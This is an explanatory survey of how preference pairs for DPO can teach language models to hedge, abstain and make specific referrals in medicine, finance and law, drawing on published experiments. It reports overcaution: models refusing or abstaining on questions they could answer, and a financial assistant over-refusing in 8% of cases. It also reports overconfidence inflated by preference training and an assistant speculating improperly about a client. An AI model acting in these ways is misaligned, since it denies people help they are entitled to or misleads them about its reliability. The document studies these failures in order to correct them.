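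One rejected response could repeat the page's advice with a correct citation, and another could give the warning without mentioning the page. The data also needs cases in which the source is right and the model's memory is out of date. For example, a new official leaflet might give a lower dose limit, and the chosen response would follow the leaflet. If the chosen response overrules the source in every conflict, the pairs will teach the model to rely on its memory over the documents.

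## Pairs that teach hedging and abstention

The same citation policy suits every model, because a claim about ibuprofen needs the leaflet's support whichever model writes it. But how a model should hedge depends on what it knows, so a pair that suits one model can be wrong for another. For example, people usually stop taking warfarin, a common blood thinner, about five days before an operation. A model that reliably gives the right number when asked should state it plainly, but a small model that gives a different number each time should say that it doesn't know.

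Some doubts are the same for every model. In the ibuprofen example, the risk depends on the user's dose and other conditions, which no model could learn from the prompt. An expert can therefore write that pair, with the hedged answer as the chosen one, and use it for any model. The same is true of pairs that teach abstention when the documents lack the answer. But when the doubt is about a fact that the model may or may not have learned in training, nobody can label the pair correctly without testing the model first.

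### Measuring what a model knows

The usual way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count the correct answers. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-2-7B-chat, using TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. Software marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The researchers counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct, which was true of 45% of the test questions.

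Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's true chance of being right is 60%, the number of correct answers will typically differ from six by one or two. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one error in ten samples, and the all-ten rule would then label it unknown. That caution may suit medicine, but it adds refusals to the training data for questions that the model could nearly always answer.

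The count also needs a reference answer, because the samples can all agree and still be wrong if the model has learned a popular myth.

Labels made for one model can do harm when another model trains on them. Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train the Llama model on a mixture of answers and refusals, first with labels based on its own knowledge and then with labels based on that of two other models:

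| Whose knowledge set the labels | Right answers | Correct refusals | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

With Baichuan's labels, the Llama model refused about four-fifths of the questions it could answer. The borrowed datasets also contained many refusals, which probably made the model more likely to refuse in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched knowledge. Still, a developer who switches to a new base model should sample answers from it and rebuild the pairs.

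### From counts to pairs

A correct answer is better than "I don't know", which is better than a wrong answer. Suppose a small model answers the warfarin question ten times and gets it right six times. The developer can pair each correct sample, as the chosen response, with "I don't know" as the rejected one. When the sample is wrong, "I don't know" becomes the chosen response. The developer can also pair a correct sample with a wrong one, but that pair teaches the model the fact, not when to abstain.

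The warfarin question therefore yields six pairs that favour answering and four that favour abstaining. Whether the model should learn to answer or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### How sure the model should be before it answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, put a number on that harm. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining when

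$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

They suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about warfarin, answering earns it 0.2 points on average at a λ of 1 and loses it 0.6 at a λ of 3. The model should answer when λ is 1 and abstain when it is 3.

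Mohamadi and colleagues used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A simplified derivation shows that DPO pairs can produce the same threshold. Treat all the model's answers to a question as a single response that is right with probability p, and let m be the margin of answering over abstaining. Pairs that favour answering have a weight of 1 in the loss, and pairs that favour abstaining have a weight of λ. The average loss is then

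$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - \lambda(1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

It reaches its minimum where its slope is zero, at

$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{\lambda(1-p)}$$

This margin is positive exactly when p is above λ/(1 + λ). When p is 0.6 and λ is 1, the margin is log 1.5, or 0.41, so training pushes the model towards answering. Raising λ to 3 changes the margin to log 0.5, or −0.69, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. The developer can apply this weight of 3 without changing the loss by including each abstention pair three times, which turns six answer pairs against four abstention pairs into six against twelve.

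The margin measures only the change from the reference model, so the result also depends on how often the reference model answers. At the minimum, the odds of answering equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of m*/beta. Suppose the reference model answers the warfarin question 99% of the time. With λ at 3 and beta at 0.1, training divides those odds by about a thousand, and the model answers 9% of the time. With beta at 1, training only halves the odds, and the model still answers 98% of the time. A high beta can therefore leave a model overconfident even if every pair has the right label and weight.

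The derivation also ignores that correct and wrong answers are different texts. In practice, DPO can lower its loss by memorising which training answers are right, which doesn't teach the model when to abstain on a new question. The threshold carries over to new questions only if the model has an internal signal that separates the questions it tends to get wrong from those it tends to get right.

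### Where a hedged answer fits

Abstaining discards any useful information the model has, whereas a hedged answer gives that information and warns that it may be wrong. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, while a hedged answer scores 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong. These made-up scores assume that hedging makes a right answer slightly less useful but prevents much of the harm of a wrong one.

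| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.08 | 0 | Hedge |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 | Hedge |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 | Answer plainly |

With these scores, the model should abstain below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above that.

The clearest pair for teaching a hedge keeps the claim and changes only the confidence. For a model that gets the warfarin question right six times in ten, the chosen response might be:

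> I think people usually stop about five days before the operation, but I'm not certain of the number.

And the rejected one:

> People usually stop about five days before the operation.

If the model answers a question correctly every time, the developer swaps the preference labels, so the example becomes an overuse pair that teaches the model not to hedge unnecessarily. Wrong answers sampled from the model can also be used in hedging pairs. If "ten days" is wrong, "I think it's ten days, but I'm not certain" is preferred to a flat "ten days". The pair does little to teach the false number because both responses contain it. Adding an SFT term would remove this protection, since it would train the model to imitate the preferred response, including the false number.

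### What DPO achieved in early experiments

Cheng and colleagues tried DPO as well as SFT. They used SFT to train the Llama model on half of their data, then sampled its answers to the questions in the other half to make pairs. For questions the model could answer, the chosen response was its correct answer and the rejected one was a stock refusal. For the rest, the chosen response was the refusal and the rejected one was a wrong answer. They also added an SFT term to the loss, because with DPO alone the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal.

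They tested the result on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that they hadn't used in training. The total is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or was right to refuse:

| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | Correct refusals | Total | Natural Questions: right answers | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
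| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |

On TriviaQA, DPO corrected much of the excess caution that SFT had caused. On Natural Questions, DPO had a lower total than SFT, but the total is a poor guide there. The model didn't know 75.4% of those questions by the all-ten rule, so refusing every question would have beaten both methods. DPO gave more right answers than SFT on both sets. The trained behaviour carried over to Natural Questions in a weaker form, with DPO refusing 61% of the unknown questions there, compared with 70% on TriviaQA.

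In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) based their pairs on how an answer sounds to someone who doesn't know the facts. Mistral-7B answered 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Software deleted the answer itself from each response, and a second copy of the model acted as a listener, deciding from the remaining wording whether to accept the answer. Correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked joint first, followed by correct answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted.

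This ordering rewards any wording that conveys the right level of confidence, whether through tone, detail or phrases like "I'm not sure". After DPO on about 14,000 pairs, the model abstained on 25% of new TriviaQA questions, up from under 1%, although none of the training responses was an abstention. Its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, which wasn't used in training, rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after DPO on correctness alone. Its informativeness score, which is generally zero for "I don't know", fell from 0.99 to 0.90, so abstention can explain only part of the gain.

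The shared top rank is a weakness for a domain policy because no pair favours a confident correct answer over a doubtful wrong one, though a patient would be better off with the correct answer. A developer could fix this by ranking the confident correct answer first.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, made pairs by sampling several short biographies of the same person, or several answers to the same medical question. They did not include "I don't know" as a response. They split each text into separate claims, and the text with the larger share of true claims was the chosen response. One version of the method checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and used the share that gave the most common answer as a substitute for truth.

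On people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data, they report an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. Compared with SFT, the version that used Wikipedia added true claims and removed false ones, while the version that relied on the model's own agreement fell just short of doing both. The kinds of question were the same as in training, so this is a narrower test of transfer than Cheng's. The method also teaches a model to leave out claims it is unsure of, but not to flag them, so the patient gets a more accurate answer with no sign of which parts are doubtful.

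A chosen response can contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO raises their probability along with the rest. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then computes the loss using only the correct sentences in the chosen response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response.

These experiments all used models that are now several generations old. Mohamadi and colleagues used newer ones and tested the threshold more directly, though with reinforcement learning. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems for each value of λ. As λ rose from 0 to 10, the share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. They report the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a test set not used in training. But in an experiment with logic puzzles, a λ of 20 made a smaller model abstain on everything. When they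 trained one model for all the penalties and stated λ in the prompt, the stated value had only a weak effect on the model's behaviour. A developer using DPO would therefore probably do better to fix λ for each domain when building the pairs than to state it in the prompt.

### How ordinary preference data rewards certainty

Hedging pairs usually make up a small part of a larger dataset, and the rest may teach the opposite. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if the answer was bad. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when they used its log-ratios as reward scores. When asked to rate their confidence on a common-sense quiz, models trained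 with DPO or reinforcement learning also gave high ratings more often than their SFT versions did.

Their remedy resembles the warfarin pair. They made two copies of each response in a preference dataset, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They marked the confident copy as preferred if the original response was the chosen one, and the doubtful copy if it was the rejected one. When they fine-tuned a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train Llama-3-8B, calibration error on school maths problems fell by 6.4 percentage points and accuracy rose by 2.7. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. They report that a DPO version also reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy.

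However, "chosen" means only that a response was better than the other one in its pair. If both responses give the wrong number of days for warfarin, this remedy still teaches the model to be confident in the better-written one. Labelling the pairs by correctness is safer for a domain policy.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of preference training in four open families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 points between the SFT stage and the preference stage, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number returned the calibration error to about its previous level. The models could still separate the answers they were likely to get right from those they weren't, so preference training seems to have inflated their confidence without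 destroying the information in it.

A judge model that labels pairs for a hedging policy therefore needs more than a general instruction to pick the better answer. Its rubric should rank "I don't know" above a confident error and below a correct answer, and the judge needs the reference answer to tell errors from correct answers. Human labellers might handle lucky guesses better, since Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a decision partly by what else could plausibly have happened. But labellers would need to see the sampling counts, because one confident, correct answer doesn't show that the model would have been wrong four times in ten.

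### Whether abstention follows uncertainty

A model that abstains more often hasn't necessarily learned when it is likely to be wrong. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on one set from 78.4% to 53.0%, because the model chose "Unknown" 42% of the time. Adding an unrelated word instead, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. The extra option hardly mattered on questions that already had four. On medical exam questions, for example, the same model's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 92.6%.

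When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as evidence that the models abstained on problems they could solve. That is true of some problems, but the models had scored about 79% on the full sets, so they were abstaining on the harder ones. With λ at 3, abstaining would be the right decision at 66% accuracy. "Unknown" can also mean that the premises of a logic problem don't settle the answer, so some of these responses may be reasoning errors rather than expressions of doubt. The effect of the random words is harder to dismiss, and it shows that the layout of a prompt can change how often a model abstains.

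Moon tested whether models respond to stakes stated in the prompt. The prompts told 12 versions of the four model families to answer only if their chance of being right was above a threshold. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a λ of 1, and 90% to a λ of 9. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one point. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar lack of response in 11 frontier models, which typically abstained on under 1% of questions even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer.

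Fine-tuning didn't reliably teach models when to abstain. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer or abstain at confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but the same line still undid the abstention. The training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. It used example decisions rather than preference pairs, but DPO carries much the same risk, because a model may learn to hedge only in one prompt format if every hedging pair uses that format.

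Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer link between abstention and uncertainty. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to a λ of 3.3.

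They also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, pushing it towards or away from the pattern that occurs in confident answers. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed furthest away from that pattern and 7.0% when pushed furthest towards it. But they had defined the pattern partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so this is a less independent test of how confidence affects abstention than it seems. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When they told the models which threshold to use, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, and they had to choose a better one from 20 paraphrases.

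These results suggest that models carry information about their uncertainty, but the prompt strongly affects whether their answers reflect it. Hedging pairs should therefore use varied prompts, including some with a request for a short answer, some with an explicit option to abstain and some with no mention of uncertainty.

The form of the hedge also matters. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as a pencil that could be in either of two boxes. When the clues didn't settle the answer, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time if it could use words like "might", 27% if it had to express uncertainty by saying "I don't know", and 80% if it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened the internal features that produce "might". This corrected 30 of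 the 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 overconfident scores. These results come from one small model, but they are a reason to write hedging pairs in words and not to expect those pairs to improve numerical scores.

The developer can test the trained model with the same sampling method used to build the pairs. Before training, the developer samples the model on new questions and groups them by how many of the ten answers were right. After training, the developer compares how often the model abstains in each group. If it abstains on 40% of the questions it used to get right every time and 45% of those it always got wrong, it has learned to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. Repeating the test with several prompt wordings would catch the failures that Moon and Ling found.

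A developer can also let software outside the model decide whether to release an answer. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced the share of questions answered from 46% to 4%. Fitting the conversion requires questions with reference answers, and it doesn't always transfer to other question sets. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on another set at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than abstaining on everything.

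### How readers react to hedges

The lower penalty for a hedged error makes sense only if readers notice the hedge and act on it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested this by showing five people answers to trivia questions, presented as a teammate's, and asking whether to accept each one. They excluded questions whose answers the person already knew. People accepted 32 of the base model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the 41 cases in which the trained model was wrong or gave no answer. They accepted about as many correct answers from the trained model (30) as from the base model (31).

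Some of that improvement probably came from abstention. If the trained model abstained as often as it did on the larger test, about 20 of its 78 responses gave no answer for people to accept. The study therefore shows that the training protected people from errors, but not how much of that protection came from phrases like "I'm not too sure".

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also cite a larger experiment from 2024, in which first-person hedges made people less likely to over-rely on a model's answers. This finding supports writing hedges such as "I'm not certain of the number" in chosen responses. They cite other work from that year in which a model's overconfidence did lasting damage to users' trust.

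Training a model to sound sure when it is right can also make it rude. One of the trained model's answers gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, claimed 100% confidence, and added "Duh." The listener model had no basis for penalising this, because the answer was correct and the tone was convincing. A patient asking about warfarin might well object to that tone, so a rubric for hedging should also cover politeness.

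## Pairs that teach referral to an expert

A hedge warns the user that an answer may be wrong, and a referral names someone who can check it. A model can add "consult a professional" to any answer without judgement, and DPO can easily teach it to do so everywhere. Preference pairs must therefore show when a referral is useful and what it should contain.

### Four possible responses

A model can respond to a medical question with a bare refusal, an answer with a stock disclaimer, an answer with a specific referral, or a plain answer. A specific referral tells the user whom to see, how soon and why. The table gives made-up examples for the ibuprofen question and for a routine question that the leaflet answers:

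| Response | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" | "How should I store these tablets?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with medical questions." | "I can't help with medical questions." |
| Stock disclaimer | "The two together raise the risk of bleeding. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional." | "Keep them at room temperature. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional." |
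| Specific referral | "Don't take any yet, because the two together raise the risk of bleeding. Ask your pharmacist today what you can take instead." | "Keep them at room temperature. Ask your pharmacist today whether your cupboard is cool enough." |
| Plain answer | "No. The two together raise the risk of bleeding." | "Keep them at room temperature, according to the leaflet." |

The specific referral is the best response to the ibuprofen question. The user probably still wants a painkiller, and the safe choice depends on details that a pharmacist can ask about. For the storage question, the plain answer is best because a pharmacist would only repeat the leaflet.

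The right referral also depends on the case. If the user has taken ibuprofen for a week and now has black stools, which can be a sign of gut bleeding, the chosen response should send them to an emergency department at once, and "Ask your pharmacist today" belongs in the rejected response. If the system prompt states that the users are hospital pharmacists, the chosen response explains the interaction and omits the referral.

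Single-fault pairs can teach the details. Suppose the chosen response ends with "Ask your pharmacist today, before you take any, because the two together can cause bleeding." Each rejected response changes one part of that sentence:

| Fault | Sentence in the rejected response |
|---|---|
| Vague about whom to see | "Ask a healthcare professional today, before you take any, because the two together can cause bleeding." |
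| Too late | "Ask your pharmacist when you next collect your prescription, because the two together can cause bleeding." |
| Too urgent | "Go to an emergency department today, before you take any, because the two together can cause bleeding." |
| Empty reason | "Ask your pharmacist today, before you take any, because it's always best to check with an expert." |

All of these responses contain a referral, so the pairs teach the model how to refer someone. To learn when to refer, the model also needs pairs built on risky and routine questions, including overuse pairs.

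### Advising the user or routing the case

Referral resembles "learning to defer", a separate line of research in which software hands the case itself to an expert, which can be a person or another model. *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard rule, which is to choose the expert with the lowest total of expected harm from errors and consultation fee.

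Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100 and using a pharmacist's time carries a penalty of 3. If the model gets one kind of question wrong 5% of the time and the pharmacist gets it wrong 1% of the time, the expected penalty is 5 for the model and 4 for the pharmacist (1 for errors plus 3 for time), so the software sends the question to the pharmacist. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, its expected penalty is 1, so the model answers.

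A referral in the model's reply leaves the next step to the user, who may ignore the advice or have no pharmacist nearby. DPO trains only the wording of the reply, but a clinic that runs its own message service can also have separate software pass the user's message to a nurse.

Montreuil and colleagues extend the rule so that the software also chooses what extra information to give the expert. They prove that this can change which expert is best, because an expert who would do badly without a document may do well with it. In a written referral, the model can apply the same idea by telling the user to take the leaflet and a list of their medicines to the pharmacy.

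### Terms, laws and vanishing disclaimers

Developers have legal reasons to want a referral policy. OpenAI forbids customers to build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also forbids them to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. An earlier version of the policy, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, applied to providing such advice in general. The law firm Baker Donelson's note *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the earlier version as essentially an attempt to limit liability, since users could still ask ChatGPT for medical or legal advice.

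Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, adopted in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

These rules restrict what a product may offer or claim, but they don't specify when a model should refer someone to an expert. Telling the user to see a doctor also may not count as a professional's "involvement". A developer who needs to meet that condition should get legal advice and probably put a professional in the process, even if the model is trained to refer users to experts.

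Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from model outputs. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the outputs for disclaimer phrases. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025). Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

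A search for disclaimer phrases doesn't show whether models have also stopped making useful referrals. It could miss "Ask your pharmacist today what you can take instead", which doesn't mention that the model isn't a doctor. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical output, adapted to the severity of the case and the type of question. This would add a warning to the storage answer, but a disclaimer adapted to the case comes closer to a specific referral.

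### ToolRLA: a financial assistant that refused too often

The most detailed account of using DPO to teach a professional boundary comes from finance. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up portfolios, funds and transactions for more than 80 investment advisers, who send it over 1,200 queries a day. It must not guarantee returns or recommend individual stocks. Because its users are the experts, the pairs teach it to stay within its role rather than refer people to an adviser, but the problem of excessive caution is the same.

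Liu trained Qwen3-14B with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. During reinforcement learning, an answer could earn up to 3 points for its format, correctness and efficiency, and lost 10 if an automatic checker found a violation. The checker searched for banned phrases and used a small classifier to detect subtler violations, such as implied forecasts.

The checker missed some violations. In Liu's example, an adviser asks whether a client has made any large recent redemptions (withdrawals from her investments). Before DPO, the model reported a $500,000 withdrawal, speculated that the client might be losing confidence in the market, and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The answer contained no guarantee or stock recommendation, but the data did not support the comment on her confidence, and the suggestion invited improper influence. After DPO, the model reported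 only that she had made one $500,000 redemption in the past 30 days.

Liu built the pairs from 2,500 real queries on sensitive subjects such as expected returns, product recommendations and client privacy, sampling four to six responses to each from the model. Two compliance officers annotated the responses, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 2,038 pairs in about three weeks of part-time work. The first two officers agreed 84% of the time, so even specialists sometimes differed on where the boundary lay.

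After the first DPO run, the model refused unnecessarily in 8% of cases. Liu added about 300 overuse pairs, in which a helpful response was preferred to an overcautious one, and raised beta from 0.1 to 0.2. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%. Roughly one in seven pairs was an overuse pair, a ratio other developers could start from, though it is untested.

Liu made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The formula from Pan and colleagues for DPO's theoretical limit shows that either could have worked alone. Suppose the reference model refuses one kind of harmless question 2% of the time, and refusals make up 6% of the chosen responses and 4% of the rejected ones. At the limit, the trained model refuses 59% of the time with beta at 0.1 and 15% with beta at 0.2. If overuse pairs make refusals equally common among the chosen and rejected responses, the model still refuses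 2% of the time at either beta. A developer with the same problem should try the pairs first, because a higher beta also weakens everything else the model learns from the data.

The headline result needs more care. Liu reports that violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, but the 12% belongs to an older system made of several separate models:

| System | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Older system of several models | 12.0% |
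| Single model after SFT | 10.5% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning with a simple reward | 6.5% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning with an additive version of ToolRLA's reward | 6.2% |
| ToolRLA, including DPO | 0.8% |

Liu doesn't report ToolRLA's violation rate after reinforcement learning and before DPO. If that rate was close to the similar systems' 6%, DPO removed most of the remaining violations, which would still be a strong result. On the benchmark's 500 queries, 0.8% is four violations and 6.2% is 31.

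In the abstract, Liu presents the fall as a result of three months of deployment, but the same figures appear in the results on Liu's internal benchmark, and the table of production results has no violation rate. Liu is the sole author and lists no affiliation. Nobody outside can repeat the test because Liu can't release the benchmark for privacy reasons. Liu also analyses 200 failures from this benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with a completion rate of 91% on 500 queries, or about 45 failures. The account of how the pairs were built and corrected is more useful than the size of the improvement.

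### Three levels of advice in medicine, law and finance

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, built a dataset that comes closer to referral. It has about 38,000 questions in medicine, finance and law. Claude 3 Sonnet answered each question at three levels:

| Level | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Give no advice or information, and recommend an expert |
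| Generic | Give general information, and stress the importance of consulting a professional |
| Expert | Give detailed, specific advice that the user can act on |

The two less informative levels include a referral, while the instructions quoted for the expert level don't call for one. None of the three levels calls for both detailed help and a specific referral, the combination that would best answer the ibuprofen question. A developer who reused these pairs would teach the model to choose between giving detailed help and referring the user to an expert.

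Shahriar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to prefer expert responses to generic ones and generic ones to avoidance. They used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the trained model's, multiplied the difference by a number λ, and added the result to the original weights. A λ of 0 gives the original model and a λ of 1 the trained one. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way, towards avoidance.

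Adjusting λ controlled the model better than a prompt did. When prompted to avoid medical questions, the original model avoided them in 30% of its answers, as judged by GPT-4. With λ at −1.2, the figure was 75%. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests that GPT-4 judged only about 20 answers per setting.

The change also spread to fields outside the training pairs. Shahriar and colleagues measured how often the model gave the avoidance response a higher probability than the other two. The original model never did. After they subtracted the difference learned from one field, the rates were:

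| Field of the training pairs | λ | Avoidance in medicine | In finance | In law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −1.2 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| Finance | −1.4 | 42% | 73% | 29% |
| Law | −1.4 | 22% | 37% | 80% |

Avoidance learned from medicine spread almost completely to other fields, while avoidance learned from law or finance spread only partly. These results compare the probabilities of prewritten responses, so they don't show what the model would write. But they suggest that a hospital's referral pairs could make a model cautious about tax questions.

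Including several fields in the training data can prevent this. When Shahriar and colleagues trained one model to prefer avoidance in medicine and finance but expert answers in law, it preferred the right level 100%, 99% and 98% of the time in a comparison test. An insurer that wants its model to explain policies in detail and refer medical questions elsewhere should therefore include pairs for both.

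The expert level also measures style more than quality. One of the adjusted models gave a user with worsening migraines an "expert" answer that listed laser surgery and brain implants among the treatments. Three people had checked whether a sample of the training responses sounded avoidant, generic or expert, but that doesn't establish whether the advice was good. A clinician needs to check the medical content of any pair whose chosen response gives detailed advice.

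### Rewriting unsafe medical answers

A developer can also start from real consultations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a health website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each answer for five risks: dangerous advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice, misinformation, and discrimination. Only 28% of the answers received one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale.

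In one exchange, a patient had worsening pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after a root canal and planned to fly the next day and then go diving. The doctor replied that there was no need to postpone the trip and prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers, with doses. The answer received the worst score. A specific referral might instead read:

> Call your dentist today, before you fly, because swelling in the neck can mean that an infection is spreading. If you have a fever or trouble breathing or swallowing, go to an emergency department now.

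Doctors wrote the original answers, so "unlicensed practice" describes what the same advice would be if a model gave it. A doctor who has examined a patient may properly prescribe an antibiotic, but a model trained on that prescription could repeat it to someone with an allergy. Even good professional answers can therefore make bad chosen responses.

GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 answers under instructions to keep accurate, useful information, avoid firm diagnoses and personal prescriptions, and recommend professional or emergency care when appropriate. Five clinicians checked 25,000 of the rewrites, with three rounds of review for each. Shi and colleagues used the checked rewrites for SFT and to guide the selection of other training examples. They didn't make preference pairs, although each rewrite could serve as the chosen response and its original as the rejected one. Authorship would confound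 such pairs, because a model wrote all the rewrites and doctors wrote all the originals.

They then varied how often SFT used the safer data instead of unscreened answers. Safety is the share of answers that a judge model placed in the two safest categories, on a set of 466 patient questions. The medical score comes from HealthBench, a broader test of health conversations:

| Share of safer data | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Medical score | Qwen3 8B: safety | Medical score |
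|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

Increasing the share of safer data from half to all raised the safety score considerably and lowered the medical score by one or two points. However, the safety score rates a refusal as the safest possible answer, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues report that few answers were outright refusals and most gave limited information with a caution, so refusals don't explain the gain. The score still doesn't measure whether the cautions were needed.

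### Choosing whom and how soon

A specific referral requires the model to judge who should handle a problem and how urgent it is. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested both judgements on messages from patients at Stanford clinics. The models had to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply, and whether the message was urgent. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label the rejected one. The study also covered three other tasks, with SFT first and DPO after it:

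| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B | After SFT | After DPO | Mistral 7B | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosis and treatment questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
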